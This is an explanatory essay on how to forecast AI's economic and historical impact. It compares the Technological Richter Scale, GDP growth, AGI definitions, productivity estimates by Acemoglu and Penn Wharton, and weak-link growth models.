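# Could AI reach the highest levels of transformative impact? The arguments and how to forecast it

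## What the top levels of impact mean and how they are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) means machines that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming, planning and research. People who study its prospects mostly agree that it will be important but disagree widely about how important. Some compare it with electricity or the internet, which changed work and daily life over several decades but left human affairs recognisable. Others compare it with agriculture, or with humans' rise to dominance over other species. The question is whether AI's impact will probably stop near electricity's or go higher, and what probability a forecaster should give to the highest outcomes.

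Impact here means how much the world changes because AI exists and people use it. Forecasters can't measure this directly, so they use substitutes: a ranking of technologies by importance, the growth rate of economic output, and definitions of how capable an AI system has to be. A forecast stated in one of these terms cannot be converted exactly into another.

### The Technological Richter Scale

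Nate Silver, the statistician and election forecaster, proposed the ten-level Technological Richter Scale in his book *On the Edge* (2024). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage at length in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* (2024). Like the earthquake scale that Charles Richter created in 1935, Silver's scale is logarithmic. Each level represents ten times the impact of the one below, so a level 10 technology has a hundred times the impact of a level 8. Big inventions are also rarer than small ones, just as magnitude 7 earthquakes are about ten times rarer than magnitude 6 earthquakes.

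Level 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower, level 2 an idea that someone carries out but never shares, level 3 a patent or prototype, and level 4 a product that somebody pays for. A level 5 invention is important in its own category, like the leading brand of windshield wipers. Level 6 is a candidate for technology of the year, with the Post-it note at the low end of the level and the video recorder near the top. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life. Silver puts credit cards at the low end of this level and social media at the high end.

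Level 8 is a technology of the century, one that disrupts society broadly and not just one industry. Silver's examples are electricity, automobiles and the internet.

Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, which indisputably changed the course of human history. Silver thinks there have been at most about ten, and lists fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press. He adds nuclear weapons as an unusual case, because they hardly affect daily life in a country that has a nuclear umbrella but were the first invention with the potential to destroy humanity.

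A level 10 technology defines a new epoch and alters the fate of the planet and its people. Silver's model for this level is the Holocene, the roughly 12,000 years in which, on his account, humans became the dominant species and began to reshape the Earth. AI taking over that dominant position from humans would count as a 10. So would other forms of a "technological singularity", a term the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil popularized for a point at which technological change becomes too fast and deep for people to foresee what follows.

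The names of the levels suggest that a level 8 comes roughly once in a hundred years, a level 9 once in a thousand, and a level 10 perhaps once in ten thousand. Level 10 fits well enough, but it has only one example, which would fit almost any frequency. Levels 8 and 9 fit badly. Electricity, automobiles and the internet all came into use within little more than a century, and only about five hundred years separate the printing press from nuclear weapons. Either large innovations now arrive more often than they used to, or the names aren't precise about frequency. Anyone who wants to use the scale to set starting odds for AI has to decide which explanation is right.

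### Where the scale is weak

Each step in earthquake magnitude is a tenfold increase in the ground motion a seismograph records, and about a thirtyfold increase in the energy released. Even for earthquakes, then, "ten times bigger" depends on which quantity is meant. Technology has no equivalent measurement. Silver's factor of ten is an analogy, and nobody has specified which quantity increases tenfold.

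The most serious use of the scale has been in a monthly survey of 339 specialists in computer science, economics, industry and policy, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked the panel for the probability that AI would stand at each level from 5 to 10 by the end of 2040, and described the scale as only "roughly logarithmic". Most of the survey's questions have rules for settling who was right, but the researchers told the panel that they would never resolve this one because it is "inherently subjective". They offered prizes for the most thoughtful explanations. No one will be able to score the answers for accuracy, but they are still informative about what experts believe. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that when the same team repeated the question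 in spring 2026, the average expert put as much probability on levels 9 and 10 together as on level 8.

People also disagree about where familiar technologies belong. Silver places the blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz disagrees, citing an estimate by the AI model Claude that microwaves have saved $4.5 trillion worth of time, against a total market value of about $2 trillion for all cryptocurrencies. After polling readers, he moves the blockchain down to a low 6 at best. He thinks credit cards could plausibly be an 8. His dollar comparison shows how hard these ratings are to settle, because time saved and the market price of an asset are different quantities. If informed people can differ by a whole level, nominally a factor of ten, over a technology as established as the credit card, a forecast for AI that depends on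 the difference between 8.4 and 8.7 is meaningless.

Silver ranks nuclear weapons by what they might do, "in expected-value terms", but ranks electricity by what it did. A forecaster who rates AI the way he rates nuclear weapons could put it at level 9 because of a serious risk that never comes about. A question about how much the world will have changed by some date calls instead for rating AI by its actual effects, as he rates electricity.

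Level 10 has the widest range of meanings. Silver's text covers both a world in which AI has taken control from people and a singularity in which it has not. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* gives a more concrete version under the name "Richter 10.0 AI". It combines AI systems that can do almost anything people can do, at least as fast and as well; robots that come close to the same standard in physical work; and advances in materials and manufacturing that widen what anyone can build. This version doesn't require AI to be much smarter than people or to be in charge. Two forecasters could therefore both put 10% on level 10 while one pictures the end of human control and the other pictures an enormous robot economy under human direction.

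### Growth in output

Economists prefer a measure with units, usually the growth of real gross domestic product (GDP), which is the value of everything an economy produces, adjusted for inflation. Growth in the richest countries has been remarkably steady. Timothy Taylor's Conversable Economist post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reproduces a graph of average income per person in the United States since 1870. It follows a straight line of 2% growth a year, with temporary departures during the Great Depression and the Second World War. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), by the economist Charles Jones, starts from the same figure.

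At the other end stands explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define it as growth ten times faster than is typical of today's most advanced economies, and set the threshold at a rise of more than 30% a year in the output of the whole world. (The American figure is per person and the threshold is for total output, so the two are not strictly alike, but population growth is far too small to close the gap.)

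| Yearly growth | Time to double | Growth over 25 years | Time to grow twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 times | about 150 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 times | about 11 years |

At 30% growth a year, the whole rise in American incomes since the 1870s would take little more than a decade. Philip Trammell notes in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) that a factor of 700 is in some sense a larger gap than the one between bare subsistence and a middle-class life today.

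Electricity, automobiles and the internet all spread during those 150 years, yet growth stayed near 2%. A technology at level 8 on Silver's scale can therefore transform society without visibly accelerating growth. Growth might have slowed without these technologies, but the graph cannot show whether it would have. So AI could be as large as electricity even if it does not raise growth above its usual range. A forecast of 30% growth implies an impact well beyond that of electricity.

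### Why GDP can mislead

Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that growth fails as a measure of impact in a world where machines do everything, which is where the measure matters most.

The trouble lies in how statisticians add up unlike goods. Real growth is an average of the growth rates of all the separate goods, with each good weighted by its share of spending:

growth = (share of good 1 × growth of good 1) + (share of good 2 × growth of good 2) + …

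This average would track how well off people are if everyone had the same tastes and divided their budget in the same proportions whatever its size. But the rich spend a smaller share on basic food than the poor do, and societies shift their spending to other things as they grow richer.

In Trammell's example, an economy at first produces only food, and the quantity of food grows 5% a year, so real GDP also grows 5%. Then someone invents the string quartet, and once performances are common, their number grows 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and now they have music too. But as food becomes more plentiful, people value each extra helping less, so its price falls and spending shifts towards quartets. When half of spending goes on each, measured growth is 3%. In the long run, nearly all spending goes on quartets and measured growth falls to 1%.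 The invention has made everyone better off but permanently lowered the growth rate. If the quartets later disappear, people have the same food and no music, just as if quartets had never been invented, yet measured GDP is lower than it would have been in that case.

Critics of GDP more often complain that it leaves out free software, home cooking or good health. Trammell treats these omissions as fixable, since statisticians could in principle ask people how much they value such things and add the answers to GDP. Better data would not fix the problem caused by the shift in spending.

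GDP has seemed reliable because richer countries really are better places to live than poorer ones, and later decades have mostly been better than earlier ones. Those comparisons hold up even in Trammell's examples. But a forecaster compares possible futures with different inventions, and there a higher GDP can fail to mean that people are better off. Full automation makes this more likely. General-purpose robots that can build more robots could very quickly multiply the supply of every existing good and also invent new ones, and people would spend their money on whatever was newest and still scarce. Digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* are already free and unlimited, and readers spend on new books instead. If the same thing happened across the whole economy, one product after another could become practically free while measured growth hardly changed.

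Trammell does not predict that outcome. If everything is automated, his middle range for the peak growth rate runs from ten times today's rate to about a trillion times, though he also considers slower growth than today's possible. The width of that range mostly shows how little the growth rate would mean in such an economy.

Growth still has some use as a measure even if Trammell is right. Years of 30% growth would be strong evidence that AI mattered more than electricity. Growth of 2% or 3% would be weaker evidence either way, so a forecaster would also want other measures. Trammell suggests tracking the economy's physical scale by its energy use, and people's welfare by a measure built from interest rates and the value they place on staying alive. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes forecasting when particular technologies will arrive, such as machines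 that build structures atom by atom or probes that copy themselves in other star systems, because even a hundredfold rise in world GDP would not show whether those exist.

### AGI and superintelligence

The remaining measures describe the AI system itself. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, about as well as they do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every cognitive field. Surveys have long treated the two as separate stages. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts expected superintelligence to follow human-level machines within thirty years.

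"About as well as people" is too vague to resolve a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote a stricter definition for its 2026 survey. An AI system on sale to the public must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, meaning one better than nine in ten colleagues, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The standard is demanding, since most professionals would fail it, but it leaves out all physical work. The outcome also depends on whether most of the panel agree that AGI exists.

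Epoch AI uses a level between AGI and superintelligence, defined as AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This level is useful because much of the argument about economic growth doesn't require superintelligence. Epoch AI points out that people often arrive at economic growth of 30% a year by asking what would happen if AI only matched human abilities but there were a great deal of it.

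### Capability, adoption and impact

AGI and superintelligence describe capability, meaning what an AI system can do whether or not anyone uses it. Silver's levels and the growth rate describe impact, which also depends on adoption. Slow adoption can hold impact back for a long time.

Murphy and colleagues built this separation into their survey. In one question they described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and told the panel to judge capability alone, since regulation, social norms or slow integration might keep people from using AI for everything it can do. They counted a capability as achieved if some system had it at no more than the cost of a human professional and with about the same reliability. A separate question covered adoption, measured as the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI, with a baseline of about 4% in November 2024. The question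 about Silver's scale covered impact. A panelist could therefore expect rapid progress in capability, a modest share of working hours and level 8 on Silver's scale without contradiction.

Forecasts of impact also need a date. In ChinaTalk's interview *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power* (2025), Silver gave roughly a 25% chance that AI astonishes everyone fairly soon and another 25% that it does so over one to three decades. He gave the remaining 50% to AI that matters more than the internet or the automobile but does not fundamentally reshape human dynamics across most fields. His probability of transformation was therefore about 25% for the next few years and 50% for the next thirty.

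These measures cover only the size of the change, whether it is good or bad. Nuclear weapons and the printing press are both at level 9, and level 10 could be an age of abundance or the extinction of humanity. The survey's reference to AI's "net impact" could cause confusion, because a panelist might read it as benefits minus harms.

There are four main positions on how large AI's impact will be. The first is that progress levels off, so AI's effects come mostly from wider use of abilities close to those it has now. The second is that AI becomes very capable but growth rises slowly, because production is still limited by the tasks that machines do badly. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call these tasks weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* The third is that growth becomes explosive. The argument for this, which Erdil and Besiroglu review, requires only that AI match people and be able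 to replace them across enough of the economy. The fourth is that AI goes far beyond people. Mowshowitz, who holds this view, thinks that any substantial advance past level 8 would lead to level 10.

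## Forecasts that assume AI will stay near its present ability

Some people who forecast a low impact from AI argue that its progress will soon slow down. Others estimate how much work existing AI can do and how quickly businesses will adopt it, then add up the gains. They don't argue that AI will stop improving, but their forecasts hold only if it does. Mowshowitz wishes that people who expect AI to stop at about level 8 would say so outright, because then everyone could discuss whether it will.

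### The case for levelling off

Many technologies follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the method nears its limits. Nobody can tell during the fast phase when it will end, so several years of fast progress don't prove that many more will follow. Mowshowitz rejects most arguments against transformative AI but finds this one plausible. Developers may lack the techniques and training data to improve their models much further, and costs may start to rise faster than benefits. AI companies reported no sign of a slowdown when he wrote in 2024, but he didn't think that proved anything.

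The rising cost of training is a strong reason to take the argument seriously. Developers have improved their models largely by training them with more computing power, and each further step takes a multiple of what the last one took. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. If costs keep growing at that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost more than $500 billion in five years. Long before then, either spending growth has to slow or progress has to come from something other than larger training runs.

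Money is already becoming a constraint. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on their savings.

Growth in the supply of AI chips has also slowed. In October 2026 Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training runs have been growing about twice as fast, and they can't keep doing so for long without taking up an ever larger share of the world's chips.

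This evidence is weaker than it may look, because growth of 2.5-fold a year still means a doubling every nine months. Epoch AI notes that hints of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Raw speed also understates how much useful work newer chips do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

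A shortage of data could also slow progress. Language models learn first from human writing, and the supply of good writing is finite. Developers have partly got round this by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. This method suits mathematics and programming, but it is much harder to apply to work where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right.

The laws of physics allow far more computing than anyone does now, but a shortage of money, chips or data could hold AI back for a decade or more, which is long enough to determine whether most forecasts turn out to be right.

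### What the newest models show

Measurements of AI capability have not shown the slowdown so far. Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that feature improved by 6 points a year.

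In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say this is above the earlier trend but caution that it is only one data point. AI companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, points to an unreleased Anthropic model that scores 186.3 on a separate scale called AECI, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

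The index has no natural unit, so a steady 14 points a year doesn't mean that AI's usefulness grows steadily. But if progress were levelling off, the line should be flattening, and it isn't. The change of pace in 2024 also weakens the S-curve argument, because even if the older way of improving models was running out, a new one took over and progress more than doubled in speed. Someone who expects a plateau therefore has to argue both that today's methods will run out and that nothing will replace them. Epoch AI thinks the growth in computing power and spending can continue through 2030.

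A plateau would not make AI's impact small, either. In 2024, Mowshowitz considered a scenario in which progress stopped about one generation after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. He still expected AI to reach level 8, and more likely 8.5, as it became cheaper and people learned to use it. A plateau now would start with much better models than that. Expecting one is a good reason to doubt that AI will reach levels 9 and 10, but a poor reason to think it will matter less than the internet.

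### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate doesn't depend on an argued plateau. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated it as a draft in 2024. He starts from a result called Hulten's theorem. If some tasks make up 5% of the economy's costs and become 10% cheaper, the economy as a whole saves about 0.5%. So the gain in total factor productivity, meaning the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, is:

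gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu builds up the two terms from three inputs:

1. **Exposure.** About 20% of the economy consists of tasks that AI could largely do. This comes from ratings of job tasks by Eloundou and colleagues in 2023.
2. **Profitability.** Only 23% of those tasks are worth automating within ten years, a figure from Svanberg and colleagues. That leaves 20% × 23% = 4.6% of the economy.
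3. **Saving.** Trials of AI assistants had found savings of roughly a quarter of labour costs. Labour is only part of what a task costs, so the saving on the total is about 15%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives about 0.7%. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) notes that readers can easily mistake this for a yearly figure. The draft's 0.71% is the gain over a decade, or about 0.07 points a year. The blog's view is that a gain ten times as large, 0.71 points a year, would be plausible.

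Acemoglu then lowers the estimate to less than 0.55%, because the early trials covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He expects smaller gains on tasks where success depends heavily on context and has no objective measure.

All three inputs describe early AI. Eloundou and colleagues judged what language models could do around the time GPT-4 came out. Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, software that interprets images, so their 23% is weak evidence of what it would cost to automate office work with a language model. The trials tested tools such as ChatGPT-3.5 and measured how much they helped a person who was still doing the job, whereas an AI that did the whole job would save far more than a quarter of the labour.

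The table shows how much the estimate depends on these choices. The first row is Acemoglu's estimate. The second changes only the exposure, using a figure that the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, drew from the same ratings. The last two rows are illustrations in which AI saves about half the labour on the tasks it affects (third row) or nearly all of it (fourth row).

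| Exposed share | Share worth automating | Saving on total cost | Gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| 40% | 23% | 15% | 1.4% | 0.14 |
| 40% | 50% | 30% | 6% | 0.6 |
| 60% | 80% | 50% | 24% | 2.2 |

The estimate rises about thirtyfold from top to bottom with no change in the method. An extra 2.2 points a year would roughly double American growth, which no technology has done since 1870, but growth would still be far below 30%.

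Part of the reason is that Hulten's theorem works only for small changes. With 100% in every column, the formula only doubles output in ten years, or about 7% a year, even though all work would then cost nothing. The formula also counts only savings on things people already make, so it leaves out new products and faster invention. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but sets aside the channels that matter most. Larger inputs can explain the gap between 0.07 and about 2 points a year, but a forecast of explosive growth therefore needs a different model.

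Acemoglu's ten-year horizon does justify some of what he leaves out. New medicines need trials, factories take years to build, and firms are slow to reorganise around a new tool. Past workplace technologies reached only 40–50% of workers in their first decade. If half of the gain in the table's last row arrived within ten years, annual growth would rise by about 1.1 percentage points instead of 2.2.

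Ten years is too long a period for a forecast to leave out improvements in AI itself. Only about four years separate ChatGPT's release from Fable 5.2. A ten-year estimate also cannot establish how large AI's impact will eventually be.

### The Penn Wharton estimate

Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, repeats the calculation for the Penn Wharton Budget Model and adds a timetable for adoption. He projects that AI will raise output by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. The boost to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then fades as businesses run out of profitable new uses.

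Arnon's exposure figure of 40% is double Acemoglu's, though both used the same task ratings. Eloundou and colleagues gave a score of 0.5 to tasks where AI could do between 50% and 90% of the work. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do half the work, and left those tasks out. Arnon went back to the original definition and counted them at 70%. Because the same ratings can produce either 20% or 40%, neither figure is reliable enough to support a precise forecast.

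Unlike Acemoglu, Arnon assumes that AI will improve. The saving on labour rises from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, and the affected share of the economy grows from just under 10% to around 15%. Part of the increase in that share comes from the faster growth of industries such as software, and the rest from more tasks becoming profitable to automate. But the set of tasks AI can do never grows, and the saving never exceeds 40%.

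These limits largely determine the result. If AI affects 15% of the economy, saves 40% of the labour there, and labour is about 60% of the cost, the gain is 3.6%, almost exactly Arnon's figure for 2075. Doubling both the affected share and the saving would raise the gain to about 14%. Arnon acknowledges much of this. He warns that his data cover only AI's initial effects, and he lists new products, new kinds of work and effects on innovation among the things he doesn't count.

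### How to spot a hidden ceiling

Readers can test any forecast for the assumption that AI will stay near its present ability. They can ask which numbers would have to change if, halfway through the forecast period, AI became able to do every computer-based task as well as an expert, at a tenth of today's cost. If the method has no place for such a change, the forecaster has held capability fixed. If some numbers would change, readers can check which AI systems those numbers describe and whether the forecaster gives a reason for expecting later systems to be no better.

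Acemoglu's estimate fails this test because all three of its inputs come from early systems and would change. His point about hard-to-learn tasks is a real argument for a limit, but it only explains why he lowers his estimate from 0.71% to 0.55%. Arnon's estimate passes in part because the savings he projects grow, but he gives no strong reason for stopping at 40%. A forecaster who predicts a plateau because they expect money or data to run out passes, even if the prediction turns out to be wrong.

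The test is worth applying to official figures too. Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget* cites a US Congressional Budget Office projection that AI will add 0.1 points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists estimates of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 1.5 from the bank Goldman Sachs. A reader can't tell from the size of a number whether the forecast assumes AI will stay near its present ability, because some economists expect very capable AI and still forecast ordinary growth for other reasons.

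### Forecasts that events overtook

Forecasters who expected steady but limited progress have recently been too cautious. In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose specialists also rated AI on Silver's scale, gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. These problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize.

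*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in November 2026. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

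One event can't refute a forecast of 20%, but the proof came little more than a year after the survey. A 20% chance spread evenly over the roughly five and a half years to the end of 2030 is about 4% a year, or about 5% for the time between the survey and the proof. A forecaster who said 20% should now suspect that it was too low.

AI nearly reached another of the panel's year-end forecasts within weeks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task the model can complete at a given success rate, based on how many hours the task takes a human expert. In late April 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asked how high it would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, people with a measured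 record of unusually accurate forecasts. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The experts' longer forecast implies something close to a plateau. They expected the record to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months, which means doubling every seven months, but their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes one and a quarter more doublings, so the doubling time would have to lengthen to roughly two and a half to three years. The medians may come from different people, and there may be good reasons to expect this. Still, anyone who gives both answers should be able to explain what would happen in 2027 to cause the slowdown. Superforecasters chose 2028 for the eight-hour mark, which implies a much milder slowdown.

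### Why success in mathematics may not carry over

Neither the proof nor METR's measurement shows that AI is about to transform the economy. A computer can check a proof with certainty, so a model can make thousands of attempts, keep the one that works and learn from the rest. Mathematics is extremely hard for people, but it is easy to learn in Acemoglu's sense because success can be measured objectively. Managing a team or calming an angry customer has no such measure. Businesses also need the same job done reliably thousands of times, while a proof has to succeed only once.

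Tests of current models show this unevenness. Lee breaks down the Epoch index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind an older Claude model at 167. Computers can check much of the work in software too, so the gap between mathematics and jobs that are harder to check may well be wider.

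*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, sets a narrower standard: an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He judges that Fable 5.2 almost meets it, but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He adds that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many. Arnon similarly rates AI as able to do about 75% of the tasks in office and administrative jobs, but only 9% in construction and 3% in cleaning and maintaining buildings and grounds.

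## The case that highly capable AI would still raise growth slowly

A forecaster can expect AI to keep improving quickly and still expect ordinary economic growth. Unlike Acemoglu's and Arnon's estimates, the two main arguments for this position set no limit on what AI can do. One is that people and organisations take decades to make full use of a new technology. The other is that automating most tasks raises output surprisingly little as long as a few essential tasks still need people.

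### How long new technology takes to spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the first argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They separate three processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new AI methods, such as a better language model. Application turns those methods into products that do a particular job dependably. Adoption happens when people and organisations start using the products and change how they work. A company can release a better model every few months without speeding up application or adoption. These later steps are slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals or regulators want evidence of reliability that only comes from careful use.

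Electricity is the standard example. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, but electrification took about fifty years to transform American factories and cities. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor, and kept the old shafts and belts, gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called this change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* says that earlier technological revolutions showed up in economic data only years or decades later, once businesses had adapted. If AI follows the same pattern, ordinary growth figures today are weak evidence about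 its eventual effect.

AI has some advantages that electricity lacked. It reaches users over the existing internet, on computers they already own. A sufficiently capable AI could also do much of the adapting itself, by rewriting a firm's software or redesigning its procedures, and new firms could organise themselves around AI from the start. These advantages matter most in office work and do less to speed up a clinical trial, a building permit or a court case.

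Slow adoption cannot explain the whole historical record. If slow adoption had only delayed electricity's effect, growth should have risen once factories adapted, but it stayed near 2% a year over the long run. In his May 2026 talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones calls it pessimistic but possible that great inventions only kept growth from slowing, and that AI will do the same for a while longer. His main explanation is different, and it would apply even if everyone adopted AI at once.

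### Why one slow task can hold back the rest

In their work on AI, Aghion, Jones and Jones argued that growth may be limited by tasks that are essential and hard to improve, however good people become at everything else. The economist Michael Kremer had earlier built a theory of economic development, published in 1993, on the related idea that the failure of one part can ruin the whole. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, broke apart in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold, and the quality of its other parts made no difference.

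Jones gives radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more of them, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and when software speeds up that part, the rest of a radiologist's work becomes more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car takes over every task in the job.

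Jones and Tonetti build a model of the whole economy on this principle. In its simplest form, total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task:

Y = (sum of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so if machines perform a task in unlimited quantity, its term in the sum falls to zero. The terms for the other tasks remain and keep total output finite.

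Suppose two tasks are equally important and σ is 0.5, which makes the exponent −1. If each task produces 100 units, total output is 50. Raising one task's output tenfold, to 1,000, raises total output only to 91. Even if that task's output grew without limit, the total would never exceed 100, so the first tenfold improvement provides more than four fifths of the possible gain.

Within a single task, by contrast, machines and people can replace each other completely. A firm uses whichever costs less per unit of the task, so more tasks pass to machines as machines improve and wages rise. For example, a machine may fully replace the person who enters data, but the firm still needs someone to negotiate contracts, however much data the machine enters.

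A firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit grows afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. This reasoning assumes that machines overtake people gradually. If a new AI system arrives already far cheaper than people at thousands of tasks, firms save a large amount at once, which an economic model of gradual improvement leaves out.

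### The gain from unlimited automation

The model gives a simple formula for an extreme case. Suppose that some tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, and machines suddenly perform them in unlimited quantity at no cost. Those tasks drop out of the sum, and output changes by this factor:

output after ÷ output before = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply it to software, which makes up about 2% of the American economy, and to all cognitive labour, which they put at a third. About two thirds of GDP goes to workers, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that pays for cognitive work. The table adds two larger shares, and each entry is output afterwards divided by output before.

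| Tasks automated without limit | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive labour (s = 1/3) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half the economy (s = 1/2) | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| All but 5% (s = 95%) | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

In the table's middle columns, unlimited free software would make the economy about 1% or 2% larger. Unlimited cognitive work would make it 19% larger at σ = 0.3. Conversable Economist reports the same 19% from Jones's published essay, for AI that replaces all cognitive labour and so half of the economy's inputs, which matches the table's entry for half the economy at σ = 0.2. Spread over twenty years, a 19% gain would add a little under one percentage point to annual growth. Even a 50% gain within a decade would add about four points a year, and the boost would end once the automation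 was complete.

These results are far below explosive growth, but they depend heavily on σ. For cognitive labour, the gain ranges from 11% to about 240% across the table. In the bottom row, where machines do nearly everything, the results range from a doubling of output to a rise of several thousandfold, so the formula hardly narrows the possibilities.

The formula also leaves the output of every other task unchanged, as though the people AI replaces stopped working. If they all moved into physical and personal jobs and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those jobs would double. At σ = 0.3, the same production function would then give a gain of 48% instead of 19%, with no extra capital. The true figure is probably between the two, because retraining on that scale would take years and many people would not manage it. In either case the gain would happen only once. For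 growth to accelerate lastingly, AI would have to speed up invention or keep taking over more tasks, and the formula covers neither.

### How easily tasks replace one another

Nobody has measured σ directly, so Jones and Tonetti rely partly on studies of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy. A review of such studies by Gechert and colleagues found an average of 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper limits on σ because firms also hand more tasks to machines when machines become cheaper, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

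Spending on computers is a second kind of evidence. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought enough more of it as its price fell to raise its share of the economy. That share rose from about 3.7% of income to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. Over the past half-century, the number of transistors on a chip has grown about 50 million times. Conversable Economist asks what somebody in 1970 would have predicted if they had known how cheap computing would become. They might well have expected most workers to become obsolete, but growth stayed at about 2%.

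This is good evidence that cheap computing did not easily replace other inputs, but those computers needed people to direct them. In the summary of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix at lightning speed while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. An AI that chooses the hypothesis takes over that task as well. Even with σ as low as Jones and Tonetti think, weak links could disappear quickly if AI learns the tasks that people now have to do, so the speed of automation matters as much as σ.

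### How fast machines have taken over tasks

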